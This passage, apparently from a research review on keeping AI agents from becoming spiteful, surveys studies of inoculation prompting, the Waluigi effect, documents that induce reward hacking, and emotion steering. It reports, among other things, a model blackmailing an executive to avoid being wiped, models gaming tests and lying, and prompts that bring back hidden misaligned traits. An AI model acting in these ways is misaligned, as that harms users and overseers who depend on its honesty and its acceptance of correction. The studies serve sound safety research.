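| Training prompt | Inoculated model, no prompt | Inoculated model, prompt restored | Original model, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" sentence | 0.0% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
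| Neutral facts | 0.4% | 22.6% | 0.2% |

In the first row, the inoculated model seems safe without the prompt but misbehaves 36.8% of the time with it. The last column shows that the original model, which never trained on the bad advice, misbehaves just as often under the same prompt. The prompt asks for malice, and this model often complies with such requests whatever its later training. The 36.8% is therefore not evidence that fine-tuning left malice behind, though it doesn't rule that out. The internal measurements suggest that fine-tuning did leave something, but in practice it doesn't make the inoculated model misbehave more than the original when someone types this prompt.

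By contrast, the conditional account fits the model trained with neutral facts well. A fact about Iceland contains no request for malice, and the original model stays harmless when given one, so the 22.6% must come from the fine-tuning. The cue was also broader than the training sentences. Unfamiliar statements of fact on other subjects produced misaligned replies 17% to 25% of the time, while the one instruction the researcher tried had no effect. Companies routinely put facts into system prompts, so a user could accidentally trigger misaligned replies from this model. Two of the same statements barely affected the model trained with the "evil" prompt.

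In this experiment, a prompt that openly described the bad behaviour was safer than a meaningless one. But the experiment covers only one base model and one dataset, and the researcher added the internal comparison with restored prompts and the test of unfamiliar facts after seeing earlier results.

### Harmless prompts that act as cues

An honest description of the trait doesn't always prevent new cues from forming. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "evil" sentence as the inoculation prompt. The model then gave misaligned replies under several harmless system prompts, including some that asked for honesty. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not, so this misbehaviour, unlike the 36.8% figure, is evidence of something the model learned.

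In another experiment, inoculation made a trait easier to trigger. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that teaches a model to adopt Hitler's persona when a question has an unusual format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to such questions. Most inoculated versions hardly ever did so without a system prompt, but the rate was close to 100% when the inoculation prompt was restored. Prompts that shared only a few words with it, or that meant the opposite, sometimes brought out the persona too. Inoculation therefore backfired, at least for anyone whose prompt happens to contain the cue. The effect depended on the wording of the inoculation prompt. When the researchers used a different one against the same persona, only close variants of that prompt brought the persona back.

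Like inoculation, mixing harmful and ordinary training data can tie a trait to a cue. The same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful dialogue. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, misalignment stayed below 0.4% on standard questions, but it rose to 25% when the system prompt asked for answers laid out like code. The helpful examples had apparently taught the model to behave well in conversations that resembled them. Training on 10,000 helpful examples after the insecure code worked much better, with misalignment at 0.41% when the coding cue was present.

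Some training methods weaken the link between the cue and the trait. When GPT-4.1 was trained on answers it had written itself under the inoculation prompt, restoring that prompt produced misaligned replies 11.6% of the time. The rate was 21.6% when another model had written the answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that both factors contribute to Anthropic's better results in reinforcement learning, where inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%.

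Wording is an unreliable guide to which prompts will act as cues. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts by the internal state they produced in two Qwen models just before the reply. The closer this state was to the average state during inoculated training, the more misalignment the prompt brought out. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for text similarity. For a model trained to write in capitals, text similarity had no predictive value, but internal-state similarity still gave a correlation of 0.90. These are only correlations, and the researchers chose the network layer where they were strongest. Even so, evaluators who know the training prompt could use this measure to choose which other prompts to test.

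### Showing the model where the trait should be absent

One possible fix is selective inoculation, which adds the inoculation prompt only to examples that show the unwanted trait. In a small experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, every training reply was in capitals and half were "evil". Selective inoculation suppressed the evil trait and preserved more of the capitalization than inoculating every example did. When the wanted habit was citing sources, selective inoculation made almost no difference.

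In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) go further with stratified inoculation. They point out that if every example carries the same prompt, nothing in the data shows the model how to behave without it. They therefore pick a small set of examples that are almost certainly free of the unwanted trait and pair them with varied prompts. Some are neutral, some are unrelated facts, and some forbid the trait. Every other example keeps the inoculation prompt. For the trading agent, the clean set would contain hard bargaining without revenge, some of it under an instruction never to retaliate.

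In the main version, clean examples made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they filled 25% of training. They tested this on six pairs of wanted and unwanted traits, using five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured leakage, which is how much of the unwanted trait appears under prompts that don't request it. Leakage was lower than with standard inoculation in all six cases, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. Leakage was still higher than in models trained entirely on clean examples. Putting bad examples into the clean set by mistake raised leakage substantially, while inoculating clean examples did little harm, so inoculation is the safer choice when developers are unsure about an example.

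Africa and Holmes tested the same method on three newer models. With a dataset that teaches models to game the measures used to judge their work, stratified inoculation cut leakage on a 0-to-100 scale from 78.4 to 16.9 in a Qwen model and from 80.7 to 17.7 in a Gemma model, but only from 44.2 to 31.3 in OLMo. The results were much worse for harassment, the tested trait closest to cruelty. Leakage fell from 24.7 to 18.2 in Qwen and rose from 8.8 to 20.3 in OLMo.

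The original cue can also still trigger the trait. In the comparisons where the original model didn't already follow the inoculation prompt, restoring that prompt made 12% to 32% of replies misaligned. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened the cue's effect by pairing it with some clean examples, but could not eliminate it. Africa and Holmes replaced the English prompt with an invented token that users cannot type, and removed the token before release. In one test on Qwen, this cut misaligned replies under the English prompt from 32% to 0.1%. An automated search with access to the models' weights still found prompts that brought back much of the trait in Gemma and some of it in OLMo. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it.

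O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble with a larger, 120-billion-parameter model in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. Before post-training, they taught the model that bad behaviour belongs to a context marked by a special token. Broad misalignment fell from 41% to 17%, but prompts resembling the training context still raised it, even without the token.

### Steering the model during training instead

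Preventative steering uses an activation direction instead of the prompt used in inoculation. Developers add the direction for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning, then stop adding it at release. Grant and colleagues found that, unlike inoculation, this can make a model less evil than it was before fine-tuning. Training on evil replies normally moves a model further along the "evil" direction, but when that direction was already added, training moved the model the opposite way. Inoculation did not help when a model was already evil, though other researchers have seen it reduce existing traits, so this limit may not be general.

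Steering may also suit sadism better because inoculation works best when the model will show the trait on request. In *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), safety-trained models refused to produce hate speech when prompted, and inoculation failed to stop them learning it from the data. An assistant that refuses to play a sadist could be equally hard to inoculate against sadism. In the same paper, steering worked for two of three traits that prompts could not reliably bring out. Removable add-ons trained to show the trait worked for all three.

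None of these experiments measured spite, and "evil" is a much broader trait. Most of the models were also small. Vengeance might be especially likely to become tied to a cue in the prompt, because it already depends on the agent having been wronged. Evaluators testing for vengeance would need to vary the system prompt as well as the provocation, and to run the same prompts on a copy of the agent from before the training. Otherwise they could mistake obedience to a nasty prompt for a vengeful character, or miss a vengeful character because no test contained its cue.

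## Whether forbidding a trait makes it easier to call up

Inoculation prompting can tie a trait to particular words in a prompt. The Waluigi effect is a broader worry that any training against a trait might make that trait easier to bring out. It is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. According to Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), training a language model to have a desirable property makes it easier for users to get the model to do the exact opposite.

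This is a stronger claim than that the trait survives training. It would mean that a user could provoke the trading agent into revenge more easily than if the developers had not trained it against spite.

### Why describing a kind character might help produce a cruel one

Part of Nardo's argument concerns how much information it takes to specify a character. Nardo treats a character as a list of traits, each with a number for its strength and direction, such as +0.8 for politeness and −0.7 for racism. Most of the information specifies which traits matter, and very little specifies the plus and minus signs. A character with probability P among all those a model can portray takes −log₂ P bits to specify. A trader who honours contracts, forgives late payment and never retaliates might be one character in a million, which is about 20 bits. The trader's opposite might also take 20 bits from scratch,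 but only a few more bits once the model is portraying the good trader.

Stories supply another part of the explanation. Nardo imagines a chatbot whose prompt has it say it hates croissants. Someone who read this at the start of a novel might suspect that the character secretly loves them and will rebel by the last chapter, and a model trained on novels would make the same prediction. Similarly, in non-fiction, a forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that somebody has been discussing them. Experiments that ask people not to think of a white bear offer a loose parallel. By this reasoning, a prompt emphasizing that the agent never takes revenge could make revenge seem more likely.

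The argument also relies on kind behaviour fitting both a sincerely kind character and one who is pretending. A pretender says nearly everything a sincere character would, so kind replies do little to tell them apart, but a cruel reply practically rules out sincerity. Nardo conjectured that long conversations therefore tend to end with the pretender, and that training on human ratings cannot remove pretenders because they behave well while someone is rating them.

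### What one cruel reply does

Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the assistant it portrays is sincere. A sincere assistant gives a cruel reply with probability 0.001, and a pretender does so with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by these probabilities:

sincere : pretending = 99 × 0.001 : 1 × 0.2 = 0.099 : 0.2

After one cruel reply, the probability of pretence is 0.2 ÷ 0.299, or about 67%, and the chance that the next reply is also cruel rises from 0.3% to 13%. A kind reply lowers the probability of pretence only from 1% to 0.8%.

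This asymmetry doesn't make a slide into cruelty inevitable, because kind replies are far more common and their small effects add up. If the assistant gives 20 kind replies first, one cruel reply raises the probability of pretence to only about 2%. If the cruel reply comes first, 24 kind ones bring the probability back to where it started. The probability of pretence, averaged over everything the assistant might say next, stays at exactly 1%. Even if sincere characters were never cruel and pretenders always were eventually, only 1% of conversations would ever turn cruel.

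A short memory could change this. Suppose a model can consider only the last 10 replies and starts with even odds that its character is sincere or pretending. A sincere character is always kind, while a pretender is kind half the time until its first cruel reply and always cruel afterwards. Ten kind replies lower the probability of pretence to 1 in 1,025, the lowest it can go with that memory. Sooner or later a cruel reply will appear, and every reply after it will be cruel. With a memory of 100 replies, though, the minimum probability would be below 1 in 10³⁰. Nardo has since accepted that the slide is not inevitable.

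The example also leaves out kind characters who pretend to be cruel, such as the gruff detective with a heart of gold. If they are common in the training text, a cruel reply is weaker evidence of what comes next.

Nardo's evidence that the change goes only one way came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. It sometimes became hostile during a conversation and, in the examples Nardo cited, did not become friendly again. People share such conversations because they are striking, so the examples are a poor sample of Bing's behavior. At least one user observed, also informally, that ChatGPT went back to normal after giving a single forbidden reply.

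### Whether training removes the pretenders

Training against cruelty also penalises a model that only pretends to be kind each time it turns cruel. If such a model slips a fifth of the time, and training works roughly like Bayesian updating, each kind reply in training multiplies the odds of pretence by about 0.8. Fifty such replies would turn odds of 99 to 1 against pretence into more than 6 million to 1.

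A pretender who never slips during training would lose no weight. Nardo's argument needs pretenders of this kind, who behave well because they know they are being watched. Such pretenders seem more plausible in a model that can recognise when it is in training. Even then, training would reduce the total weight of cruel characters, and those left would be the hardest to catch in a test. That would be dangerous, but cruelty would be harder to call up than before, except perhaps for someone who knew what would prompt the remaining pretenders to turn cruel.

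The argument about information also works less well for simple traits. Cruelty is everywhere in human writing, and a model has no need of lessons in kindness to learn what it is. If one character in a thousand is cruel, picking out a cruel one takes about 10 bits from scratch. After training, a user has to reverse the sign and also overcome the training itself. Forbidding the trait makes it easier to call up only if

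bits to reverse the sign + bits to overcome the training < bits to specify the trait from scratch

The right-hand side is small for plain cruelty, so the condition is unlikely to hold. It is more likely to hold for an elaborate character. Suppose developers write a long document for the trading agent that lists every form of revenge it must avoid and the excuses a vengeful trader might give. Reversing that document would take a few words, while writing it from scratch would take many more. Spite probably falls in between, because vengefulness is common in text but unconditional spite is rarer.

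It also isn't obvious what the opposite would be. The opposite of a kind assistant might be a cruel one, an indifferent one or merely a rude one. The opposite of an agent that never retaliates might be one that punishes theft proportionately, which many developers would welcome. Reversing one trait also leaves the others in place. Early jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules, often produced a version of ChatGPT that was still friendly and informative but had fewer restrictions. A reversed trait could be much worse in a system that had learned to track people's suffering closely in order to reduce it, because the same skill would help it cause suffering.

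### A theorem and the conditions it needs

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, derive a form of the effect mathematically. They treat a model as a blend of personas, each of which assigns its own probabilities to the possible outputs o:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

The weights β add up to 1. Suppose training raises the kind persona's weight by δ, while a limit ε restricts how far the model's overall log-probabilities can move. Developers often impose a limit like this to protect a model's other abilities. Let h measure how strongly the kind persona prefers some outputs to others. Let c measure how far a hostile persona shares those preferences, so that c is negative when the two conflict. If this is the only hostile persona, and no persona that leans towards kindness loses weight, then the hostile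 persona's weight must rise by at least

(δh² − εh) ÷ |c|

apart from a small error term. With h = 1, δ = 0.1, ε = 0.04 and c = −0.5, the rise is at least 0.12. Strengthening the kind persona would by itself move the model by 0.1, which is more than the limit allows, so something has to pull it back.

The result depends heavily on where the extra weight comes from. Since the weights add up to 1, other personas must lose a total of 0.22 in this example. If those personas also favour kindness, their loss can offset the effect of the extra weight, and the hostile persona need not grow. It has to grow only if the weight comes from personas that lean neither way. Strictly, the theorem's single-villain case counts these neutral personas among those that may not lose weight, which leaves no source for the extra weight, so the case can arise only if that condition is relaxed. The effect also disappears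 if developers allow a larger overall change, because the formula gives zero once ε reaches δh.

Even where the theorem applies, the limit ε keeps the model's overall behaviour almost unchanged. The hostile persona gains weight, but the kind persona offsets it. Cruelty would become easier to call up only if a prompt could bring out the hostile persona without the kind one, and the theorem doesn't address whether prompts can do this. Lee, Kondor and Ngo present the analysis as a theoretical baseline, and their personas need not correspond to anything a researcher could identify inside a trained model.

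They also prove that, for the same limit on overall change, bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it can reduce bad outputs more than strengthening the kind persona alone. If this holds in practice, developers should provoke spite during training so that they can train against it, rather than avoid the subject.

### Evidence from trained models

The existing evidence on the Waluigi effect is less direct than a controlled experiment would be. In such an experiment, researchers would train one copy of a model against cruelty and another on the same amount of unrelated material, then compare how much prompting it takes to make each copy cruel.

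Nardo pointed to jailbreaks, including one that treated the chatbot as a secret rebel whom the user had come to free. These show that models could still produce forbidden behaviour, but not that forbidding it made it easier to elicit, since a model without safety training would often have done the same things when simply asked. Nardo also cited experiments in which larger models, and those with more training on human ratings, more often expressed a wish not to be shut down. But a wish to keep running isn't the opposite of being helpful, so this is better evidence for a general worry about such training than for the Waluigi effect.

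Emergent misalignment gives a better comparison. If forbidding malice made it easier to produce, models that had never learned to refuse harmful requests should be harder to make malicious. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans reports that a base model, which has only been pretrained, seems to have the same propensity for emergent misalignment. So did the version of GPT-4o without safety training that Wang and colleagues tested. However, these experiments used fine-tuning to bring out the malice, while the Waluigi effect is mostly about prompts.

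*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* provides the clearest case of training on a good character also producing its opposite. The researchers trained a model on benevolent goals matching those of the good Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the bad Terminator from the first film. Its training had contained only good goals, so it must have drawn the bad ones from what it already knew. This supports the idea that specifying a character can also specify its opposite. But the Terminator is unusual because it has a famous evil version linked to a specific date. An ordinary helpful assistant has no such counterpart, unless stories about AI provide one.

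Prohibitions can also backfire when training rewards the forbidden act. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how developers measure success, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model hints about such exploits and then trained it on programming tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that models behaved worse when the prompts strictly forbade hacking. On the persona account, this may be because a character who cheats after being told not to is disobedient as well as opportunistic. Forbidding revenge in the trading agent's prompt would be risky if the agent were scored on whether it finishes ahead of its rivals. The harm would come from the reward, so a prohibition that the rewards support should not have the same effect.

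### Learning from text that training only penalises

A model may have to memorise something to avoid it reliably. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) tested whether a model can later output what it memorised in this way. The experiment used the tiny model Pythia-160M and passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn from a set of 26.

The model first learned to write random passwords after the word "regular". Roger then used DPO to make 2,560 specific passwords extremely unlikely after that word. He repeated each one 60 times so that the model had to memorise it. In the last phase, the model learned to write 95% of these passwords after the word "reverse", while the penalties after "regular" continued. The remaining 5% never appeared after "reverse", so the model had seen them only as passwords to avoid.

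Even so, the model partly applied the new rule to these passwords. At the effect's peak, it gave their correct tokens 13% more probability than chance, or about 4.3% per token instead of 3.8%. The effect was consistent across eight runs, but Roger had to freeze the second half of the network while the model memorised the passwords, so that the knowledge was stored where the model could use it with other prompts. The effect also required the two prefixes, appeared in only some Pythia models, and vanished when Roger held back a quarter or more of the passwords.

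The 2023 experiment showed that a model can learn from text it has only been penalised for, but this has little bearing on cruelty, because the passwords were new information and a language model has already read about cruelty in pretraining. Roger makes the same point about jailbreaks, which usually draw out content that the model could produce before its safety training. The result matters more for examples that contain something new. Developers who search for situations that bring out spite may discover unfamiliar ways to ruin a rival, and penalising the agent for using these methods could also teach it how they work.

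### Text that condemns or denies a behaviour

Developers could also train a model on documents about spite, such as essays that condemn it or reports that AI systems don't take revenge. The model might learn the behaviour simply because the documents describe it.

Research on false facts gives some reason for concern. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote tens of thousands of realistic documents that treated a false claim as true, then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them. The model came to use the claims in its reasoning and mostly defended them when challenged. Telling it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false lowered its belief only slightly. It gave up claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, more readily. Labelling the documents as false weakened belief only in these egregious claims. A model might therefore come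 to believe a plausible story about vengeful trading agents from a document that calls the story a myth. However, this evidence concerns beliefs, and a model can believe that other agents are vengeful without becoming vengeful itself.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues measured how models behaved after training on documents they wrote about Anthropic's model Claude. In one set of documents, Claude often engages in reward hacking, and in the other it never does. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking, and both used words related to it about equally often. If mentioning a behaviour were enough to teach it, both sets should have increased reward hacking.

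| Model | Measure | Before | After "never hacks" documents | After "often hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Reward hacking | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Largest model | Reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Claude Haiku | Reward hacking | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Claude Haiku | Reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

In both models, the documents that denied the behaviour made it somewhat rarer, but they also made the models reason more often about how to get reward, especially the larger one. The researchers think this happened because some of these documents argued that following the user's intentions is the best way to maximise reward. The models apparently learned to focus on reward as well as to behave better. An essay arguing that spite is bad strategy because rivals will retaliate could have a similar side effect, since it gives an agent no reason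 to avoid spite when rivals can't retaliate.

The reduction in reward hacking persisted after reinforcement learning towards helpful, honest and harmless replies, but not after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. These experiments were preliminary. They also used very large amounts of text, 92 million tokens in the set where Claude never hacks, so a few essays about spite would probably have much less effect.

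Practice may affect a model more than the documents it reads. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that, instead of condemning reward hacking, presented it as compatible with being aligned. The model then practised on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating. If the documents had changed what cheating meant to the model, learning to cheat should not have made it broadly misaligned, but it did. Documents that condemn spite might be similarly weak if an agent is then rewarded for spiteful acts.

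This evidence suggests that what a text claims about a model's behaviour matters more than whether it mentions the unwanted trait. Documents that show an agent settling a theft fairly seem safer than detailed accounts of revenge with a warning attached, though no one has directly tested either kind with spite.

### Whether research on sadism could spread it

Buhler separately worries that most work on reducing sadism, including research, draws attention to the subject and could spread values and ideas that encourage sadism. Buhler thinks it very unlikely by default that any agent would cause suffering on an enormous scale out of sadism, so it is unclear whether worrying about this possibility makes it more or less likely.

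The ideas could spread through people or through the text used to train AI systems. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument about AI risks in general. It cites the experiment by Hu and colleagues and warns that published descriptions of how AI might cause harm could make autonomous systems more likely to act on them.

The experiment gives only limited support to this. The documents in which Claude often hacks roughly doubled reward hacking in the largest model and led Haiku to deceive more. But they amounted to 150 million tokens about a single behaviour, and they described Claude as already behaving this way. After realistic post-training, the most harmful effects almost disappeared. A handful of papers on sadism would be a tiny part of a pretraining dataset that already contains a lot of cruelty, including stories about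 evil AIs. The worry is more serious for ideas that are still rare, such as a specific account of how an AI system could gain from threatening to cause suffering.

An experiment could settle much of the question for AI systems. Researchers would add realistic amounts of text about AI sadism to pretraining, in separate versions that warn against it, analyse it neutrally or present it as expected. After post-training, they would test each model for sadistic choices, alongside a control trained with none of this text. Fine-tuning the models further would also help, because Hu and colleagues found that the influence of documents about AI behaviour can stay hidden and then reappear. Their models showed little focus on reward after supervised training, but those trained on documents saying that Claude often hacks became much more focused on it once a later task rewarded hacking.

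To study this in people, Buhler suggests checking whether sadism and similar traits became more common after they became well known, and running surveys or experiments. The historical evidence would be hard to interpret because publicity often follows an increase in the behaviour. A randomised survey could avoid this problem by giving some participants an article about sadism and others an article on another subject, then comparing their attitudes to revenge and deserved suffering. But it would measure small shifts in ordinary readers, and Buhler is also concerned about the rare person who might one day control a powerful AI system.

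## What human thought and emotion suppression suggests about AI

People who try not to think about something sometimes end up thinking about it more, though the evidence for this is more mixed than many people believe. Nardo's account of the Waluigi effect draws on this idea, and an AI system trained to avoid revenge might have the same trouble. But only some of the human evidence concerns anything that resembles training.

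### The white-bear experiment

In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think about a white bear, and to signal whenever they did. The researchers then told the same people to think about the bear. This group thought about it more often than people who had been told to think about it from the start.

Wegner later proposed ironic process theory, in which avoiding a thought takes two mental processes. Suppose a dieter wants to stop thinking about cake. One process takes effort and searches for something else to think about, such as holiday plans. The other automatically checks whether cake has come to mind. The checking takes almost no effort, but it makes the dieter sensitive to anything related to cake. This does little harm as long as the dieter has enough attention to spare to keep thinking about holiday plans. If the dieter is stressed or busy, the search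 falters while the checking continues, and thoughts of cake get through.

The theory explains the later return of the thought differently. Someone trying to avoid thinking about the bear might look around the room and concentrate on a computer. The computer becomes linked to the bear in memory and later reminds them of it.

### How large the effects are

These two effects need separate measurements, because a person might suppress a thought successfully and still have it return later. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) combined 31 studies that compared people suppressing a thought with people concentrating on the same thought. This is a demanding test of the first effect, because suppression counts as backfiring only if the people suppressing the thought have it more often than the people concentrating on it.

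The table gives the results as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. A positive value means the people who suppressed the thought had it more often, or it came to mind more easily for them.

| Period | Extra mental load during suppression | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression | No | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression | Yes | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
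| Afterwards | Studies with and without load | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.35 |

People were good at suppressing thoughts when they had no other demands on them. When they also had to memorise a string of digits, work under time pressure or endure pain, trying to suppress a thought made it come up more often. Earlier meta-analyses had not found this reversal, but they had not looked separately at studies that added such demands.

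The rebound after suppression was small. When Wang and colleagues corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they could no longer distinguish it from zero. They caution, however, that the correction is imprecise when results vary as much as these did. An older meta-analysis, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, found a small to moderate rebound that depended on which thought people suppressed and how researchers counted its occurrences.

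Part of the rebound may also come from the choice of comparison group. In some studies, this group has to think about the bear in both periods. Its members may run out of things to think about bears by the second period, which would make the suppression group's count look high.

If the same pattern held for AI, an agent trained against spite would behave well in ordinary tests but act spitefully during demanding tasks. Developers could check for this by having a rival steal from the trading agent during a long and difficult negotiation. Whether they should expect such a failure depends on whether AI models have anything like the two processes in Wegner's theory.

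### Practice at stopping a thought

Some psychologists have trained people to suppress thoughts, with better results. Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, gave 120 adults in 16 countries three days of online training in suppressing either fearful or neutral thoughts. The suppressed fears did not rebound. People remembered them less well and found them less vivid and upsetting. They also reported less anxiety and depression, and the improvement in depression was still present three months later. People with high anxiety or pandemic-related post-traumatic stress benefited most, although therapists often advise such people against suppressing their thoughts.

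The difference may come from the task. In a white-bear experiment, people have to keep a thought away for several minutes however they can. In retrieval-suppression experiments, they repeatedly see a reminder and practise stopping the memory or image it would normally bring to mind, so they learn a new response to the reminder.

*The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, a review of both kinds of experiment, describes similar results from other retrieval studies. In one, people who suppressed imagined scenes of events they feared later remembered them less well and felt less anxious about them. In another, people who suppressed memories of their own immoral behaviour found that the memories intruded less often and caused less distress. That may be good for the person, but feeling less bad about past wrongdoing won't necessarily make someone behave better.

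Retrieval practice resembles AI training more than the white-bear task does, because it also changes later responses through repetition. These studies therefore weaken the case that suppression must backfire. But the participants were trying to get rid of thoughts that distressed them, whereas a spiteful person may enjoy imagining a rival's ruin. The studies don't show that practice at stopping such thoughts would remove the wish to see the rival ruined.

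### Telling a language model not to mention something

Researchers have tried versions of the white-bear task on language models. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models, from the very old GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Each prompt introduced a topic, told the model not to mention a particular word, and then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text. One prompt asked for a piece about a trip to Paris that didn't mention the Eiffel Tower. The researchers measured how likely the model was to produce the forbidden word next.

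They compared this probability with its average after the longest stretches of added text, where they expected the instruction to have little remaining influence. They expressed the difference in bits, so a rebound of one bit means the word was twice as likely as in the comparison. Most models showed a rebound soon after the instruction. The rebound was strongest when the added text was about the same topic and weakest when it repeated the surrounding text. GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, with little rebound or even the opposite effect.

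Much of this could be explained by language models' tendency to reuse words that have just appeared, since an instruction not to mention the Eiffel Tower contains the word "Eiffel". Mann and colleagues used prompts without the instruction as a control, but removing the instruction also removes its mention of the word. To show that the prohibition itself backfires, they would have needed prompts that mention the word without forbidding it.

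Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) included this comparison in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B requests such as describing an Arctic environment. Some versions didn't mention white bears, some asked the model to include one, and some told it not to mention one. Others ruled out the bear by description, such as "a large white mammal living in the Arctic", or ruled out something unrelated, such as flowers. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect each concept from the model's internal activity.

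The probes detected the concept most strongly when the prompt asked for it, less strongly when the prompt forbade it, and much less strongly when the prompt left it out. Tests with forbidden descriptions gave the same order in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Ramnauth and Scassellati found no consistent sign overall that forbidding a concept makes it more active than asking for it, as the strong form of ironic process theory would predict, and they say their result is not the full white-bear effect. Only some of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words it uses, focused more on the concept when the prompt forbade it.

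A model has to process the words "white bear" to obey an instruction about them, so unsurprisingly a probe can find the concept. When the researchers looked only at the last token, the difference between forbidden and absent concepts peaked in the third layer and then shrank. When they averaged over all the tokens, the difference lasted through most of the network, but that average includes the tokens that name the bear. Describing the bear in the instruction instead of naming it reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the description also conveys the concept.

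When told not to use a term, the model used it in none of its replies, compared with 10% when the prompt didn't mention it and 48% when the prompt asked for it. The true rate may be higher than zero, since the researchers excluded replies that broke the prohibition from their analyses of suppression. The remaining replies were still slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than replies to prompts that left it out (d = 0.23). For example, when told not to mention self-harm, models often wrote about safety planning and psychiatric care.

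For the trading agent, this suggests that a system prompt forbidding revenge would keep the idea of revenge active while the agent worked. That could matter if someone later found a way around the instruction, although having the idea active is not the same as having a motive for revenge.

### Emotions that affect behaviour without showing in the text

Evidence about emotion is more relevant to motives, because emotions change what people do. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied whether something similar happens in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model. They had it write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They then used the model's internal activity on these stories to extract an activation direction for each emotion. They stress that these directions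 don't imply that the model feels anything.

In one experiment, the model had to write programs that passed a set of tests, but no program could pass them all legitimately. One task asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than was realistically possible. The test lists happened to follow a regular pattern, so the model could either report that the required speed was unrealistic or pass the tests with a shortcut that would give wrong answers on other lists.

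Across seven such tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers steered it strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they steered it strongly towards it. Steering away from "calm" had a similar effect to steering towards "desperate". On the list task, the unsteered model cheated 30% of the time, and moderate steering towards "desperate" raised this to 100%.

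The two kinds of steering sometimes left different traces in the text. When steered toward less calm, the model wrote in capitals and included a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. In one example of steering toward more desperation, it cheated while its written reasoning stayed methodical and showed no emotion, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect desperation.

The researchers also tested whether the model would blackmail someone. In the scenario, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that it will soon be wiped and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model because the released one was too likely to recognise the test. In one form of the scenario, the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time without steering, 72% with moderate steering towards "desperate", and never with the same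 amount of steering towards "calm".

Steering the model toward anger produced something closer to spite. Mild steering increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model instead told the whole company about the affair. Blackmail might have saved the assistant from being wiped, whereas exposing the affair gave up its leverage and hurt the executive anyway. This is only suggestive, since the researchers had to steer the model hard to get this behaviour.

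Removing a negative emotion could also make the model behave worse. Steering it away from "nervous" made it blackmail more often and express fewer moral reservations about doing so. Something like nervousness had apparently been restraining it. Training against malevolence that made an agent calm and confident in every situation might therefore remove this restraint along with the anger.

When the researchers steered the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm", it became more likely to go along with users' doubtful claims, and steering in the opposite direction made it harsher. One user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered model politely suggested coincidence, while the version steered towards "loving" told the user that their art connected past and future. Developers who train against cruelty by rewarding warmth would need to check whether the model also becomes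 more likely to go along with doubtful claims.

Spite was one of the 171 emotions. Compared with the pretrained model, the finished assistant showed less activity along the "spiteful" direction just before it replied. Activity for "playful" and "enthusiastic" also fell, while activity for "gloomy" and "brooding" rose. Ordinary post-training seems to have made the assistant's normal state less spiteful. The researchers didn't test how easily later training could reverse this, so the result isn't evidence that the spite is gone.

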